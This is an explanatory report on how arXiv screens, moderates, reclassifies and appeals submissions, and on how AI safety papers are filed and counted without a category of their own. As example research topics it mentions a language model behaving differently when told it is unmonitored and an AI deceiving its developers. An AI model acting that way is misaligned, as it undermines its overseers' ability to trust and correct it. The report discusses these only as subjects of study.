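# How arXiv screens, admits and classifies AI safety papers

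## What arXiv is and who runs its computer science section

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository of scientific papers. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, and it now holds more than three million papers from eight fields, among them physics, mathematics, computer science and statistics. Authors pay nothing to post and readers pay nothing to read. arXiv does not peer review what it posts, but volunteer experts and a small staff screen submissions first. They turn some away and decide under which subject heading the others appear. Most machine learning research reaches its readers through arXiv before peer review, or without it, and much research on the safety of AI systems travels the same way.

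arXiv accepts both preprints, which are scientific manuscripts that have not been peer reviewed, and postprints, which a refereed journal has accepted (Physics Today, 2026). It grew out of an email list. In 1989 the string theorist Joanne Cohn, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was emailing unpublished manuscripts to other string theorists. Ginsparg later suggested that Cohn automate the list, and Cohn told him to give it a try. He did so in 1991 and added a website in 1993.

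Journal review can take months, and authors have good reasons to post a preprint first. Jones (2026), introducing an interview with Greg Morrisett, who then oversaw arXiv at Cornell University, mentions that preprints let authors claim an idea early, get feedback from colleagues and give readers a way round paywalls. In *CoRR*, an account of the computer science section's first year or so, the Cornell computer scientist Joseph Halpern reported that the major computing publishers he had checked with all allowed preprints on public repositories, while some publishers in fields such as medicine and chemistry refused papers that had already appeared on the web. Speed probably matters even more to AI safety researchers than to most, because a test of how a particular language model behaves is most useful while people still use that model, and developers now replace their models within months.

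Posting early also has drawbacks. Some conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, and a public preprint can reveal them. In the interview with Jones, Morrisett worried most that journalists and others treat a paper's presence on arXiv as a stamp of approval. It is a weak one, since by Morrisett's account arXiv is, roughly speaking, likely to accept whatever "looks and smells like a scientific paper", though moderators do reject homework assignments and the occasional cold fusion paper.

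### The founding of the section in 1998

In the 1990s computer scientists put their papers online on personal pages and departmental servers. They had no single place to submit or search for papers, and a paper could disappear after its project ended. In May 1997 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, set up a committee to plan a repository for the whole field.

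Halpern describes three designs that the committee considered. It could join the Los Alamos archive, now arXiv, which worked and had a full-time staff but offered no interface for other repositories to connect to. It could join the Networked Computer Science Technical Reference Library (NCSTRL), a common search interface to the technical reports of about a hundred institutions. NCSTRL was designed to be open, but Halpern and Lagoze note in *The Computing Research Repository* that its servers managed documents within an institution and allowed neither open submission nor moderation. Or the committee could build a new system, which would take time, money and expertise. It chose a hybrid of the first two. The Los Alamos software would take in papers and notify readers, and NCSTRL would include the resulting collection in its searches. The Computing Research Repository, or CoRR, opened on 15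 September 1998, and arXiv's computer science section still carries the name.

The Los Alamos software also brought the physicists' way of working, in which authors submit their own papers and pick a subject area, and a moderator for that area looks the papers over. Halpern thought that paying librarians to catalogue the papers would be far too expensive. In 1998, moderators checked whether a paper was related to the subject and did not assess its quality or novelty, but their remit is wider now.

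The availability of moderators also shaped the subject areas. ACM already had a stable and complete classification scheme, but the committee chose not to rely on it alone because it did not map well onto the way academics divided up the field, and finding moderators for its major topics seemed difficult. The committee instead drew up a list of 33 subject areas, gave each a moderator, and asked authors to supply an ACM classification as well. Halpern expected the list to change with demand. Subject areas have needed willing moderators from the beginning, which is relevant to newer fields such as AI safety that have no subject area of their own.

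The founders made two more decisions that still matter to authors. They meant papers to stay up permanently, with each new version alongside the old ones. They also kept a filter on who could submit, which the physicists had wanted as an easier way to reject "crackpot" papers. The software let anyone from a university or a government or industrial research laboratory submit. Everybody else had to ask and give a minimal argument that they were engaged in research. Halpern was not sure the filter suited computer science, where it is harder to list the places where research happens, but at that point it had kept nobody out.

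After an initial flurry, CoRR received slightly under one submission a day. It held about 1,800 papers, half of them from an older archive on computation and language, and Halpern thought it was too early to tell whether it would catch on. In 2025, the section took in 136,823 papers, according to arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025*. That is about 375 a day, and close to half of everything arXiv added that year.

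### From Cornell to an independent nonprofit

Ginsparg moved to Cornell in 2001 and took arXiv with him. The university library housed it first, followed in 2019 by the computing college and later by Cornell Tech, the university's applied science campus in New York City. Throughout that time, Cornell had final authority over policy. The page for the *Computer Science archive* still described this arrangement in April 2026, with the section's editorial committee as consultants.

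By then Cornell and arXiv had agreed to part, in large part because of money. According to Physics Today, arXiv spent about $6.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year and ran a deficit of $297,000. Cornell Tech had been covering the deficits but could not continue because federal funding cuts were squeezing the university. Morrisett also thought that the Cornell name put donors off, especially in Europe and Asia, where some would rather give directly to arXiv. Universities are also not used to paying what good software engineers cost. Ginsparg argued that a university exists mainly for its students, staff and alumni, and that a worldwide exchange of papers on this scale is not central to that purpose.

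On 1 July 2026 arXiv became an independent nonprofit corporation, arXiv, Inc. It is only partly independent for now. Its founding members, Cornell and the Simons Foundation (a New York science charity that has funded arXiv since 2011), each appoint four of the eight directors, and their special role ends by 31 July 2031, according to arXiv's page on its *Board of Directors*. The full board may add up to four more directors. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, chairs the board. Four of the first eight directors are physicists or cosmologists and only one, Morrisett, is a computer scientist, although nearly half the papers arXiv now receives are in computer science.

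The first chief executive is Penelope Lewis, a chemist by training who came from AIP Publishing, the publishing arm of the American Institute of Physics. Her appointment took effect on 17 August, according to the announcement reprinted in Price (2026). Authors will have noticed little change, because the staff moved to the new organisation, the advisory councils stayed in place, and submission works as it did before.

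### Who decides what

Nearly 30 paid staff run arXiv for all eight fields. They maintain the software, check that submissions meet technical requirements and handle all correspondence with authors.

Volunteer moderators with the highest degree in their field judge the content, and arXiv lists just under a hundred of them for computer science. Most hold university posts, a few work at companies such as Google and IBM, and one is listed as an independent researcher. Several moderators usually share a category so that somebody looks at new submissions every day. If they had evenly split the computer science papers accepted in 2025, each would have approved about 1,400, besides reviewing the ones they rejected. The actual workload is far less even because machine learning receives many more papers than most other categories.

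Each section has a committee above its moderators. The computer science committee had 14 members in April 2026, with Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, as section chair. ACM still has a seat, and another member is Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI. An author with an unusual case can ask the staff to pass it to the section chair. Chairs review whether the procedure was right and seldom override a moderator's judgement of content, so for most papers the decision rests on the opinion of one or a few volunteers whom the author may not contact.

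The section chairs meet in the Editorial Advisory Council, which acts as the editorial board for all of arXiv. It sets moderation standards, keeping them as uniform across fields as it can, and guides the recruitment of moderators. arXiv created the council in July 2023 by splitting an older scientific board in two, according to UKSG (2023), a British association for librarians and publishers. The Editorial Advisory Council took over moderation policy and process, and a science council took over long-term strategy. A third council represents libraries and other institutions.

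The council has editorial duties but is formally an advisory body. The chief executive appoints its members and runs arXiv from day to day, and the board has final authority. A researcher who wants a paper reconsidered therefore deals with the staff, and through them with moderators and perhaps a section chair. Changing a rule would mean persuading the council and, ultimately, the chief executive.

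### From upload to announcement

A newcomer to a subject area first needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author, who vouches that the newcomer belongs to the field. The submitter then uploads the paper and proposes a category. Staff check the files, and moderators consider the content and category. If nobody objects, arXiv releases the paper with its next announcement.

At announcement, accepted papers become public and go out in the category mailings, the emails that many researchers use to keep up with their field. arXiv announces papers at 20:00 US Eastern time from Sunday to Thursday, according to its *Availability of submissions*. A paper that arrives on Tuesday morning can be public that evening, while one that arrives late on Friday afternoon waits until Monday. arXiv assigns the permanent identifier, the number by which other papers cite this one, only at announcement and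 does not back-date it, so a paper held in moderation has no arXiv number to cite.

A category is one of arXiv's subject classes, each with a short code, such as cs.LG for machine learning or cs.CY for computers and society. Every paper has one primary category, under which arXiv files it, and may also have cross-lists, which are other categories where it appears. A study of how a language model stores facts might have cs.LG as its primary category and cross-lists to cs.CL (computation and language) and cs.AI (artificial intelligence). It would have a single identifier, but subscribers to any of the three categories' mailings would receive it. A cross-list can also be in a different section from the primary category. In 2025 the computer science listings included 15,395 papers whose primary category was in another field. Moderators can change the primary category and can add or remove cross-lists.

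The current *Category Taxonomy* lists 40 subject areas, up from 33 in 1998. Two of the 40 are aliases for categories in mathematics and in electrical engineering, and none is for AI safety. In this report, an AI safety paper is one whose main aim is to understand or reduce harm from AI systems. That includes work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI governance.

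## 1998 to 2024: how a submission is checked, held, reclassified or declined

Suppose an endorsed researcher submits a paper to cs.LG that tests whether a language model behaves differently when told that nobody is monitoring it. The paper then goes to moderation. In 1998, moderation meant that a volunteer checked whether a paper was related to its subject area. By 2015, software was screening submissions before moderators saw them. Under the rules in force in November 2026, moderators may also refuse a paper because they think it lacks originality or significance.

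### The first checks

The author can follow a paper through four status labels, which arXiv explains in *Submission Status*. An unfinished upload is "incomplete", and arXiv deletes it after 14 days without an update. After the author submits the paper, it is "processing" while arXiv's software analyses it, usually not for long. If the software finds nothing that needs a person's attention, the paper becomes "submitted" and joins the queue for the next announcement. Otherwise it goes "on hold". Further checks by software or people can still delay a queued paper, and the author can take it out of the queue to make changes.

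Much of the early checking is clerical. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016), a sociological study of how arXiv filters physics papers, quotes Ginsparg on what raised a flag, such as an author who always swaps first and last names or who uploads the same text twice. At the time arXiv had fewer than six full-time staff for about 100,000 submissions a year, so software had to do most of the sorting. By August 2019 authors were submitting 600 to 800 articles a day, according to arXiv's blog post *Our Moderation Process* (2019).

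### The text classifier

After the file checks, a program compares the paper's vocabulary with that of papers already in each category. The version that Reyes-Galindo described was a naive Bayes classifier, a standard tool for sorting text. It ignores the few hundred most common words and looks at the technical ones. In general form, such a classifier scores each category like this:

P(category | words) ∝ P(category) × P(word 1 | category) × P(word 2 | category) × …

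Here P(category) is the share of all papers that belong to the category, and P(word 1 | category) is how often the first word appears in that category's papers. The category with the highest score becomes the suggestion. If "reward" were five times as frequent in machine learning papers as in security papers, each appearance of the word would multiply the odds of cs.LG over cs.CR by five. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently, which they do not, but it still sorts papers well.

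Moderators see the scores and still make the final choice of category. One told Reyes-Galindo that he did not always agree with the suggestions, but that once he had decided a paper belonged elsewhere, the program usually suggested the category he had in mind. Long-serving moderators said their workload had visibly fallen since the classifier arrived. Reyes-Galindo does not say when it arrived, but it was in use by his 2015 interviews. Public code for a classifier that works on abstracts alone dates from July 2017, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it as a contribution from Facebook.

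Ginsparg built the classifier to sort papers by subject, then noticed that papers that fitted no category were often what physicists call crackpot work. A second program analysed style by counting only the most common words, such as "the" and "of", whose frequencies follow a regular pattern in any language. Ginsparg plotted papers by these counts using principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few. Physics and computer science papers fell in different places, and some papers fell far from everything else. He called the result "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering". His explanation was that people who train in a field pick up its way of writing without noticing, while outsiders do not.

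Papers flagged by these programs get closer scrutiny but are not automatically refused. Somebody who learned about AI alignment from online forums may well write in a style far from the computer science average, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the argument. Any estimate of how often this happens would be a guess, since Reyes-Galindo studied physics and gives no error rates. He does point out that arXiv updated the filters partly from moderators' past decisions, so earlier judgements about what belongs on the site affected which later papers got a second look. The moderators he interviewed resisted the idea that the scores strongly shaped their decisions, and he left the question open.

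### What a moderator looks at

According to Reyes-Galindo, arXiv used "negative moderation", under which a paper went out on schedule unless someone flagged it, even if no moderator had approved it. A moderator could leave a flagged paper in the category its author had proposed, move it to another specialist category, move it to a general category that few specialists read, or refuse it.

Ginsparg wrote in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) that moderators usually decide from the title and abstract, and look for a "minimal bar of plausible interest to the research community". The five physics moderators whom Reyes-Galindo interviewed relied on quick cues such as a familiar name, a current topic, the field's usual methods and sensible references. They read very few papers in full, although one had occasionally spent two or three hours on a doubtful case. They refused a paper if they thought a competent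 journal editor would reject it without sending it to referees, and when in doubt they accepted it. One moderator thought he had refused three to five papers in ten years, but he changed papers' categories fairly often.

These cues work less well for authors the moderator doesn't know, and they have worked less well for everybody since language models became common. In an interview with Singh (2025), a researcher at the institute Data & Society, Ginsparg described moderation as "career review", in which a seasoned moderator could tell at a glance whether an author knew the field. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day this way. A paper written by a language model can have a reasonable abstract and reasonable paragraphs, and its flaws show only when somebody tries to follow the logic. Ginsparg was therefore building new detectors, which again used patterns in common words,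 along with text density and the bullet-point structure typical of model output. He meant them to flag papers for closer human review, since many authors use a language model only to tidy their English.

### Holds

While a paper is on hold, arXiv either emails the author with instructions or resolves the hold without any action from the author. arXiv warns that this may take several days because of the volume of submissions, and that deleting and resubmitting the paper will take longer. A paper on hold does not expire, and arXiv states no maximum length for a hold.

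How long authors wait depends a good deal on the category. In samples of arXiv's listings from 2015 to 2026, at least nine in ten papers in cs.LG, cs.AI and cs.CL became public within two working days of submission. In cs.CY, half did, but about one in ten took 21 working days or more. These figures cover only papers that arXiv eventually posted. The reason for the longer waits in cs.CY is not known, but it may receive many papers that were first proposed for another category and took time to move. A month's wait is a real drawback for a study of current AI policy.

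### Grounds for refusing a paper

arXiv's rules give examples of grounds for declining a paper and leave it free to decline for other reasons. Four of the grounds matter most here:

- **Lack of research.** The paper does not contain original or substantive research. Course projects, research proposals, news and political material all come under this heading.
- **Weak scholarly form.** The paper lacks proper sections or references, its tone is not neutral or professional enough, or it needs significant revision.
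- **Low interest.** Moderators do not expect the paper to be of lasting scholarly interest to the communities they represent.
- **No community served.** The paper fits none of arXiv's categories, or its intended readers belong to a field that arXiv does not cover.

arXiv also refuses plagiarised or falsified work and papers that the submitter has no right to post. If an author sends several similar papers, it may ask for a single combined one.

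*Policies for specific content types* has a longer list of writing that arXiv typically does not accept, including opinion pieces, proposals for future research, workshop summaries, undergraduate research and "very short work".

A paper reporting a test of a language model is unlikely to be declined on these grounds if it is written up properly. The risk is greater for conceptual safety papers, which might argue that a certain kind of AI system would be dangerous, or set out problems for researchers to solve, without reporting an experiment or proving a theorem. They are most likely to be declined for lack of research, because a moderator skimming the abstract may take the argument for an opinion piece. Research agendas, which are common in AI safety, closely resemble the proposals for future research that arXiv may decline. A governance paper that calls for a particular law may break the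 rule against information about political causes, which applies even when the cause is of special interest to academics. It may also contain no computer science, in which case a moderator can say that arXiv does not serve the paper's intended readers. Weak form is the easiest problem to fix, since an author can add references and tone down the language without changing the argument.

When arXiv refuses a paper for lack of research, the author gets a stock sentence and little else. In *Opinion 191*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2025) complained that arXiv had turned down a paper by Jesús Guillera, who already had forty articles on the site, because it did "not contain sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". Zeilberger still thought that moderators generally do a good job. A year later the psychologist Ulrike Hahn received the same sentence about her paper. In *Is AI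 killing scientific reform?*, Hahn (2026) objected that other researchers are supposed to judge whether research is original and substantive, and that preprints exist so that they can do so openly and quickly.

Hahn's objection is a good one against the wording of the rule but weaker against having a filter at all. Subscribers to a busy category get long lists of new papers every working day, and Ginsparg wrote that moderators block many attempts each week by non-scientists to use arXiv as a megaphone. But an author who receives the stock sentence cannot tell whether the moderator found the argument thin, took the paper for an opinion piece or thought it added nothing new, and each would call for a different revision.

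### How one moderator drew the line

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, founded an archive on computation and language around April 1994. It later supplied half of CoRR's early papers, and he went on to moderate its successor, cs.CL. In *Moderating principles* (2022), he described in unusual detail the rules he had developed over 22 years for deciding on submissions. He stressed that they were his own and did not bind other moderators.

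Shieber accepts three kinds of scholarly article. An analytic article asks a specific question and answers it, for instance by proving a proposition or showing whether a new method beats an old one. It should describe its methods in enough detail for someone to start replicating it. A synthetic article systematically brings together other scholarly articles and tries to be exhaustive. This includes review articles, although arXiv's computer science section has required them to pass peer review first since October 2025. A dataset article describes a new collection of language data and must make the data openly available. Shieber typically rejects anything else, and he often sees papers whose whole thesis is, as he puts it, "I did a thing", such as building software.

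Shieber does not require an analytic article to be novel, interesting or even correct, because he leaves those questions to reviewers. This standard is close to 1998 practice and more lenient than arXiv's general rules, which now let moderators decline a paper for lacking originality, novelty or significance. Two moderators could therefore treat the same paper differently while both following the rules. Ginsparg acknowledged in 2017 that there were "inevitably some minor policy differences" between moderators of different subject areas, and that decisions about literature reviews and commentaries were subjective.

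By Shieber's standards, the test of the language model is plainly an analytic article, even if the model behaves the same way in both conditions. A conceptual paper could also qualify if it answered a definite question through argument, though his examples are proofs and comparisons of methods, and an informal argument about future AI systems resembles neither. A short research agenda would probably fail. Shieber often sees two- or three-page papers that sketch an idea without results, and he rejects them even when a workshop has published them and the idea may be worth pursuing. He leaves some room for "more fully worked out proposals with useful details", so a long, specific agenda would have a better chance.

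Shieber also checks whether a paper belongs in cs.CL. It needs some connection with human language, a requirement he interprets very broadly, especially for cross-lists. He thinks subscribers lose more by missing a relevant paper than by having to skip an irrelevant one. A safety paper about language models should have little trouble getting a cross-list from a moderator who thinks this way.

He is stricter about computer science content. He has rejected "some excellent papers" in formal linguistics because they used no substantial computer science ideas. He also turns away papers that apply standard language-processing methods to health records or student essays, since any contribution they make is to medicine or education. He suggests other repositories for such work but admits that many fields lack a good one. The same reasoning would exclude much writing on AI governance from cs.CL, though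 it might be accepted in another computer science category.

Shieber finds it hardest to judge papers that join a language topic to a distant field, such as his invented example of a theory of meaning based on quantum gravity. He typically rejects them because he has neither the time nor the inclination to work out whether they are scholarship or a crank's manifesto. He concedes that he might be rejecting a real breakthrough, but thinks its author could have explained it in terms a specialist would understand. This is probably the most useful part of his account for people who write conceptual safety papers, because their field has its own vocabulary and borrows from philosophy, economics and decision theory. A moderator who cannot tell from the abstract what a paper claims may well refuse it, even if the work is good.

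### Moves between categories, and appeals

Reclassifying a paper is milder than declining it, and at least among physics moderators it was more common. Moderators can move a paper before or after it is announced, and the timing makes a large difference to how many people see it. If a moderator moves a paper testing a language model from cs.LG to cs.CL before announcement, it goes out in the cs.CL mailing. If the move comes later, the paper appears under cs.CL on the website, but arXiv does not announce it again to cs.CL subscribers.

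Only an author can appeal a paper's reclassification or refusal, following the procedure in arXiv's *Appealing a moderation decision*. The author submits the appeal to staff through the user support portal. It must describe the research content in detail and explain how the paper fits the requested category. If the paper was refused, the author must also attach a copy. Staff acknowledge the request and pass it, with the earlier correspondence, to appellate moderators, who consider both the appeal and the original decision. They settle most appeals within two weeks. An author who has heard nothing four weeks after the acknowledgement may ask for an update.

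If the appeal succeeds, arXiv may still ask for changes to the paper. If it fails, the author gets the result without detailed feedback and cannot appeal again, although the section chair can review the procedure in unusual cases. arXiv will not consider repeated requests that add nothing new.

In some cases arXiv will consider an appeal only after a conventional journal has accepted the paper, which can make posting a preprint harder than publishing in a journal. Reyes-Galindo describes a researcher whom arXiv kept out of hep-th, the category for theoretical particle physics, until a high-profile journal had accepted the paper, although physicists normally use arXiv to share work before peer review. arXiv says that it may still decline work that a journal has published.

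Even a successful appeal over category is less useful because arXiv does not announce the paper a second time. Many readers learn of new papers only from the mailings, so a paper moved into cs.LG two weeks late will have missed most of its intended readers. An author who wants to reach particular readers does better to settle the category before announcement, if arXiv gives them the chance.

### The Helbig case

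In 2020 the astrophysicist Phillip Helbig submitted a paper on the flatness problem, a long-standing puzzle about the geometry of the universe, to astro-ph, arXiv's astrophysics section. arXiv moved it to general physics (gen-ph). The paper appeared in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, one of the oldest journals in the field. Baez and Helbig (2022) describe the case in a post on the blog of the mathematician John Baez, who thought the paper clearly belonged in astro-ph.

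The move to general physics mattered because of that category's reputation. According to Reyes-Galindo, Ginsparg created it for authors who had proper credentials but whose papers interested no existing community, and physicists commonly regard it as the place for crackpot work. General mathematics has a similar role. Helbig thought that appearing in the wrong category could be worse than not appearing at all.

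Helbig appealed. By his account, arXiv took more than three months to give him a reason, and did so only after the cosmologist Max Tegmark threatened to complain to its sponsors. The reason was that the paper lacked "substantiveness". arXiv gave Tegmark a different explanation, mentioning legal risk and an agreement with SCOAP3, a consortium that pays for open access to particle physics journals. Helbig offered to leave the paper in general physics with a cross-list to astro-ph, but arXiv refused. The chair of the physics committee told Helbig that he could not investigate disputes over individual papers, and Cornell said it was not the university's role to interfere. arXiv's officers also told him that an author may not withdraw a paper after it has been moved, although the software allowed it. The appeal ended after more than four months, and the paper never appeared on arXiv.

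Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later sent a reply, which Baez quotes but did not understand. Sigurðsson would not discuss individual papers with third parties. He wrote more generally that the SCOAP3 agreement constrains how arXiv handles appeals based on journal publication, and that arXiv's policies have to follow legal advice and court rulings because people sue it.

Part of the reply makes sense. If arXiv automatically accepted papers from certain journals, it would have to choose the journals, and authors who had published elsewhere could sue over the choice. That is a reason not to promise Helbig a place in astro-ph just because *Monthly Notices* had published the paper, but it does not explain why a moderator thought the paper unsuitable or why Helbig and Tegmark heard different reasons. arXiv does not discuss individual papers, so only Helbig's side is public, and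 the moderator may have had an objection that nobody passed on to Helbig. Even so, Helbig got a reason only with the help of a famous colleague, which most authors do not have.

Helbig wanted arXiv to tell authors about a reclassification before announcing the paper, and to let them accept it, propose another category, appeal or delete the paper. He also asked for concrete reasons, an appeal body outside arXiv and near-automatic acceptance of papers from major journals. Baez, having dealt with cranks who argue endlessly, understood why arXiv limits appeals, but thought the limits leave some good authors with no effective appeal. Letting authors delete a paper before announcement seems the easiest of these requests to meet. It would take moderators almost no time and would keep a paper from appearing permanently in a category that damages it.

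The case applies only partly to computer science. Reyes-Galindo identifies only the general physics and general mathematics categories as quarantine, and a safety paper that moderators move from cs.LG to cs.CY still lands in a category with a real readership. The formal linguistics papers that Shieber rejected are a closer parallel, although he published his reasons. He thought these papers were good work too, but the researchers lost access to the readers they wanted because he judged, as moderator, that the work belonged to another field.

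### How many papers arXiv refuses

Refusals were rare for most of arXiv's history. Reyes-Galindo cites an analysis of all physics submissions from July 2014 to June 2015, which found that moderators rejected slightly under 1% outright, though he notes that the share may have been much higher in prominent categories such as hep-th. Baez quotes a news article from early 2022 in which Sigurðsson put refusals at perhaps 1% of submissions, or around 150 of the about 15,000 papers submitted each month across all fields.

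The refusal rate has since risen above the old 1%, but arXiv's officers have not given a new figure. Ginsparg told Singh in 2025 that refusals had climbed sharply since 2023, mostly because of new submitters who had learned from chatbots how to produce something that looks like a paper. In July 2026 Sigurðsson told the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026) that the number of papers on hold had grown even faster than the refusal rate, and that arXiv eventually refused many of them.

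None of these figures separates one computer science category from another, and arXiv does not publish its refusals by subject, so nobody outside arXiv can test whether safety papers fare worse than others. Counts by category would help only a little, because safety papers have no category of their own and would be mixed with other papers in cs.AI or cs.CY. A proper test would need the titles and abstracts of refused papers, to identify those on safety and compare them with similar papers on other topics, but arXiv treats submissions as confidential, much as a journal does. Public complaints are a poor substitute because they come from the authors who felt most wronged and were willing to say so. Helbig reports that several colleagues who agreed with him kept quiet for fear that arXiv would ban them.

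## 2016 to 2026: where safety papers are filed without a category of their own

arXiv has no category for AI safety. The word "safety" appears only once in its *Category Taxonomy*, in the description of nuclear theory, which excludes safety and reactor construction. Authors must therefore choose a primary category that arXiv created for other purposes, and most safety papers fit more than one.

### What the categories cover

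arXiv staff have posted a *Machine Learning Classification Guide* on its blog, but the taxonomy matters more in a dispute. An author who appeals for a different category has to argue from the taxonomy's descriptions, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*. Most of them are only a few lines long.

The description of cs.LG is the broadest. It covers "all aspects of machine learning research" and lists robustness, explanation and fairness among them. Interpretability is a kind of explanation, so it belongs there. So does much of the work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse), which is about robustness. Almost any experiment on a trained model fits too, because arXiv also accepts cs.LG as the primary category for applications of machine learning. The statistics section has its own machine learning category, stat.ML, for papers on the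 same methods "with a statistical or theoretical grounding". A proof about what a training method can guarantee could go in either category.

arXiv defines cs.AI mainly by what it leaves out. It covers all of AI except vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems and language, which have their own categories. The examples given are expert systems, theorem proving, knowledge representation, planning and uncertainty. On a strict reading, cs.AI would exclude nearly every experiment on a current AI model, since machine learning produced all of those models. The strict reading does leave room for conceptual work, such as an argument about how any system that plans towards a goal would behave.

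The other three descriptions are narrower. cs.CL covers natural language processing and excludes work on programming languages and formal logic unrelated to human language. cs.CR covers all areas of security, though none of its examples (authentication, public-key cryptography and proof-carrying code) involves AI. cs.CY covers the impact of computers on society, computer ethics, public policy, law and education. It is the only one of the six whose description clearly includes AI governance.

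A few smaller categories also overlap with safety research. cs.MA covers multiagent systems, cs.GT covers game theory, and cs.HC covers how people use computers. cs.GL (general literature) includes "predictions of future trends", a description that would fit a forecast of AI capabilities.

The table below matches common kinds of safety paper to these descriptions. The matches are based only on the wording, and a moderator might well classify a particular paper differently.

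| Kind of safety paper | Closest category | Others that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the internal parts of a language model do | cs.LG | cs.CL, cs.AI |
| Training a model on people's judgements of its answers | cs.LG | cs.CL, cs.HC |
| Finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards | cs.CR | cs.LG, cs.CL |
| Testing whether a model can break into computer networks | cs.CR | cs.LG, cs.AI |
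| Proving what a training method can guarantee | stat.ML | cs.LG |
| Studying failures among several interacting AI agents | cs.MA | cs.GT, cs.AI |
| Arguing that capable AI systems would seek power | cs.AI | cs.CY |
| Forecasting AI capabilities | cs.CY | cs.GL, cs.AI |
| Proposing a licence for AI developers | cs.CY | none |

Only the licensing proposal has just one suitable category. Authors have discretion over where to file the rest, and their choices can be surprising. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected the field's papers and analysed them with machine learning. Its primary category is cs.CY, though cs.AI, cs.LG or cs.DL (digital libraries) would also have been defensible.

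There is little published evidence on where safety papers are filed. Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2022 that most alignment papers were in cs.AI, despite that category's narrow definition. Most of the growth in research on language models came later, so the balance may have shifted towards cs.LG and cs.CL. A paper can also be cross-listed in cs.AI while having a different primary category.

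### What the choice changes

The primary category largely determines who judges the paper. The study from the previous section tests whether a language model behaves differently when told that nobody is monitoring it. If the author proposes cs.CL, moderators may ask, as Shieber did in *Moderating principles*, whether the paper has something to do with human language and contains some computer science. A cs.CR moderator would more likely look for a security problem, such as an attacker or a system to protect. In cs.LG the same paper is an ordinary experiment on a trained model. None of these moderators needs to know anything about AI safety, and for an experiment this hardly matters.

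Familiarity with AI safety matters more for conceptual papers, which a moderator can mistake for opinion pieces. A specialist in planning or knowledge representation, two of the subjects that cs.AI officially covers, may never have encountered research on how an AI system might come to deceive its developers, a topic familiar to people who follow AI safety.

The category also affects the wait. Delays in cs.CY are long, averaging six working days in the samples of listings from 2015 to 2026, and are similar to those in arXiv's catch-all categories. General physics also averaged six days, and general mathematics and "other computer science" averaged nearly seven, though the samples for these three were small. Moderators probably move many papers into those categories from elsewhere, and the similar delays make it more likely that they do the same with cs.CY.

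Cross-lists can matter as much to readers as the primary category. A governance paper with cs.CY as its primary category and a cross-list to cs.LG reaches the same subscribers as one filed the other way round. The choice of primary category affects which moderators consider the paper first and how long it is likely to wait.

The lack of a safety category is harder on readers than on authors. Anyone who wants to see every new safety paper has to follow at least cs.LG, cs.AI, cs.CL, cs.CR and cs.CY, and skip most of what arrives. A reader who follows only cs.LG will see many interpretability papers but miss most governance papers. Policy researchers who follow only cs.CY will often miss the experiments their proposals depend on, unless the authors cross-listed the papers.

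### Counting papers that have no label

The missing category also makes the field hard to measure. Anyone can look up how many papers arXiv posted in cs.CR last year, but a researcher who wants to count safety papers first has to decide what qualifies as one and then find a way to identify them.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in safety research from 2015 onwards, but a severe lack of work on concrete policies. A later review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), dates the start of the growth to 2016 and attributes it partly to the spread of deep learning. The review also ranked the words in titles and abstracts by tf-idf, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one paper but rare across the collection. Terms such as "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" stood out, which the review attributes to the amount of literature on safe reinforcement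 learning (training a system by trial and error without letting it do damage in the process). A reader in 2026 would expect terms about language models to rank near the top.

Kirchner and colleagues tried to count the alignment papers on arXiv directly. They took 707 papers from reading lists that people in the field had compiled by hand and trained a classifier to recognise similar ones. When they ran it on cs.AI, it identified another 4,621. The lists therefore contained perhaps one in eight of the papers that the classifier marked as relevant.

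That ratio probably arose both because the lists missed many papers and because the classifier was too lenient. Many of the lists dated from 2020 or earlier and nobody had updated them, so the first version of the data appeared to show alignment research declining after 2020. Kirchner and colleagues recognised this as an artefact and corrected it. The classifier covered only cs.AI, so it could not find papers that appear only in cs.CL or cs.CR.

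*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a more recent project, used citations instead. Its author, a former quantitative trader new to the field, wanted a way to find relevant datasets and techniques and found that none existed. The author first asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for as many safety papers and lists of safety papers as it could find, which produced about 350. About 8,000 papers cited at least three of those, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. The resulting database now holds close to 4,000 papers, each with a summary and tags.

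Following citations finds papers regardless of their category or wording. But the result depends on the first 350 papers, as the author points out, and the method will miss a line of work that those papers leave out. Work that never went on arXiv is also under-represented. When a reader suggested adding Transformer Circuits, a website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, the author found that most of its articles were already in the database through their arXiv versions, but two were missing.

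Kirchner and colleagues found more than 5,300 papers by the middle of 2022, but the later database has fewer than 4,000, even though it runs into 2026 and includes the years of fastest growth. Neither count is necessarily wrong. The classifier accepted anything that resembled alignment research, while the database required both links to a particular set of papers and a confident judgement from Claude. With a gap this large, any single figure for the number of safety papers on arXiv depends as much on the search method as on the size of the field.

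*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts from vocabulary. Its authors read surveys from both fields and wrote down 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. A paper with at least one match went to a language model, which decided whether it was really about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper then received a score:

score = safety keyword matches ÷ (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches)

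A paper with a score of 1 counts as pure safety, and one with a score of 0 counts as pure ethics. Papers with scores in between are mixed. For example, a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match would score 0.75. By this measure, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics, and only 609 (9.5%) were mixed.

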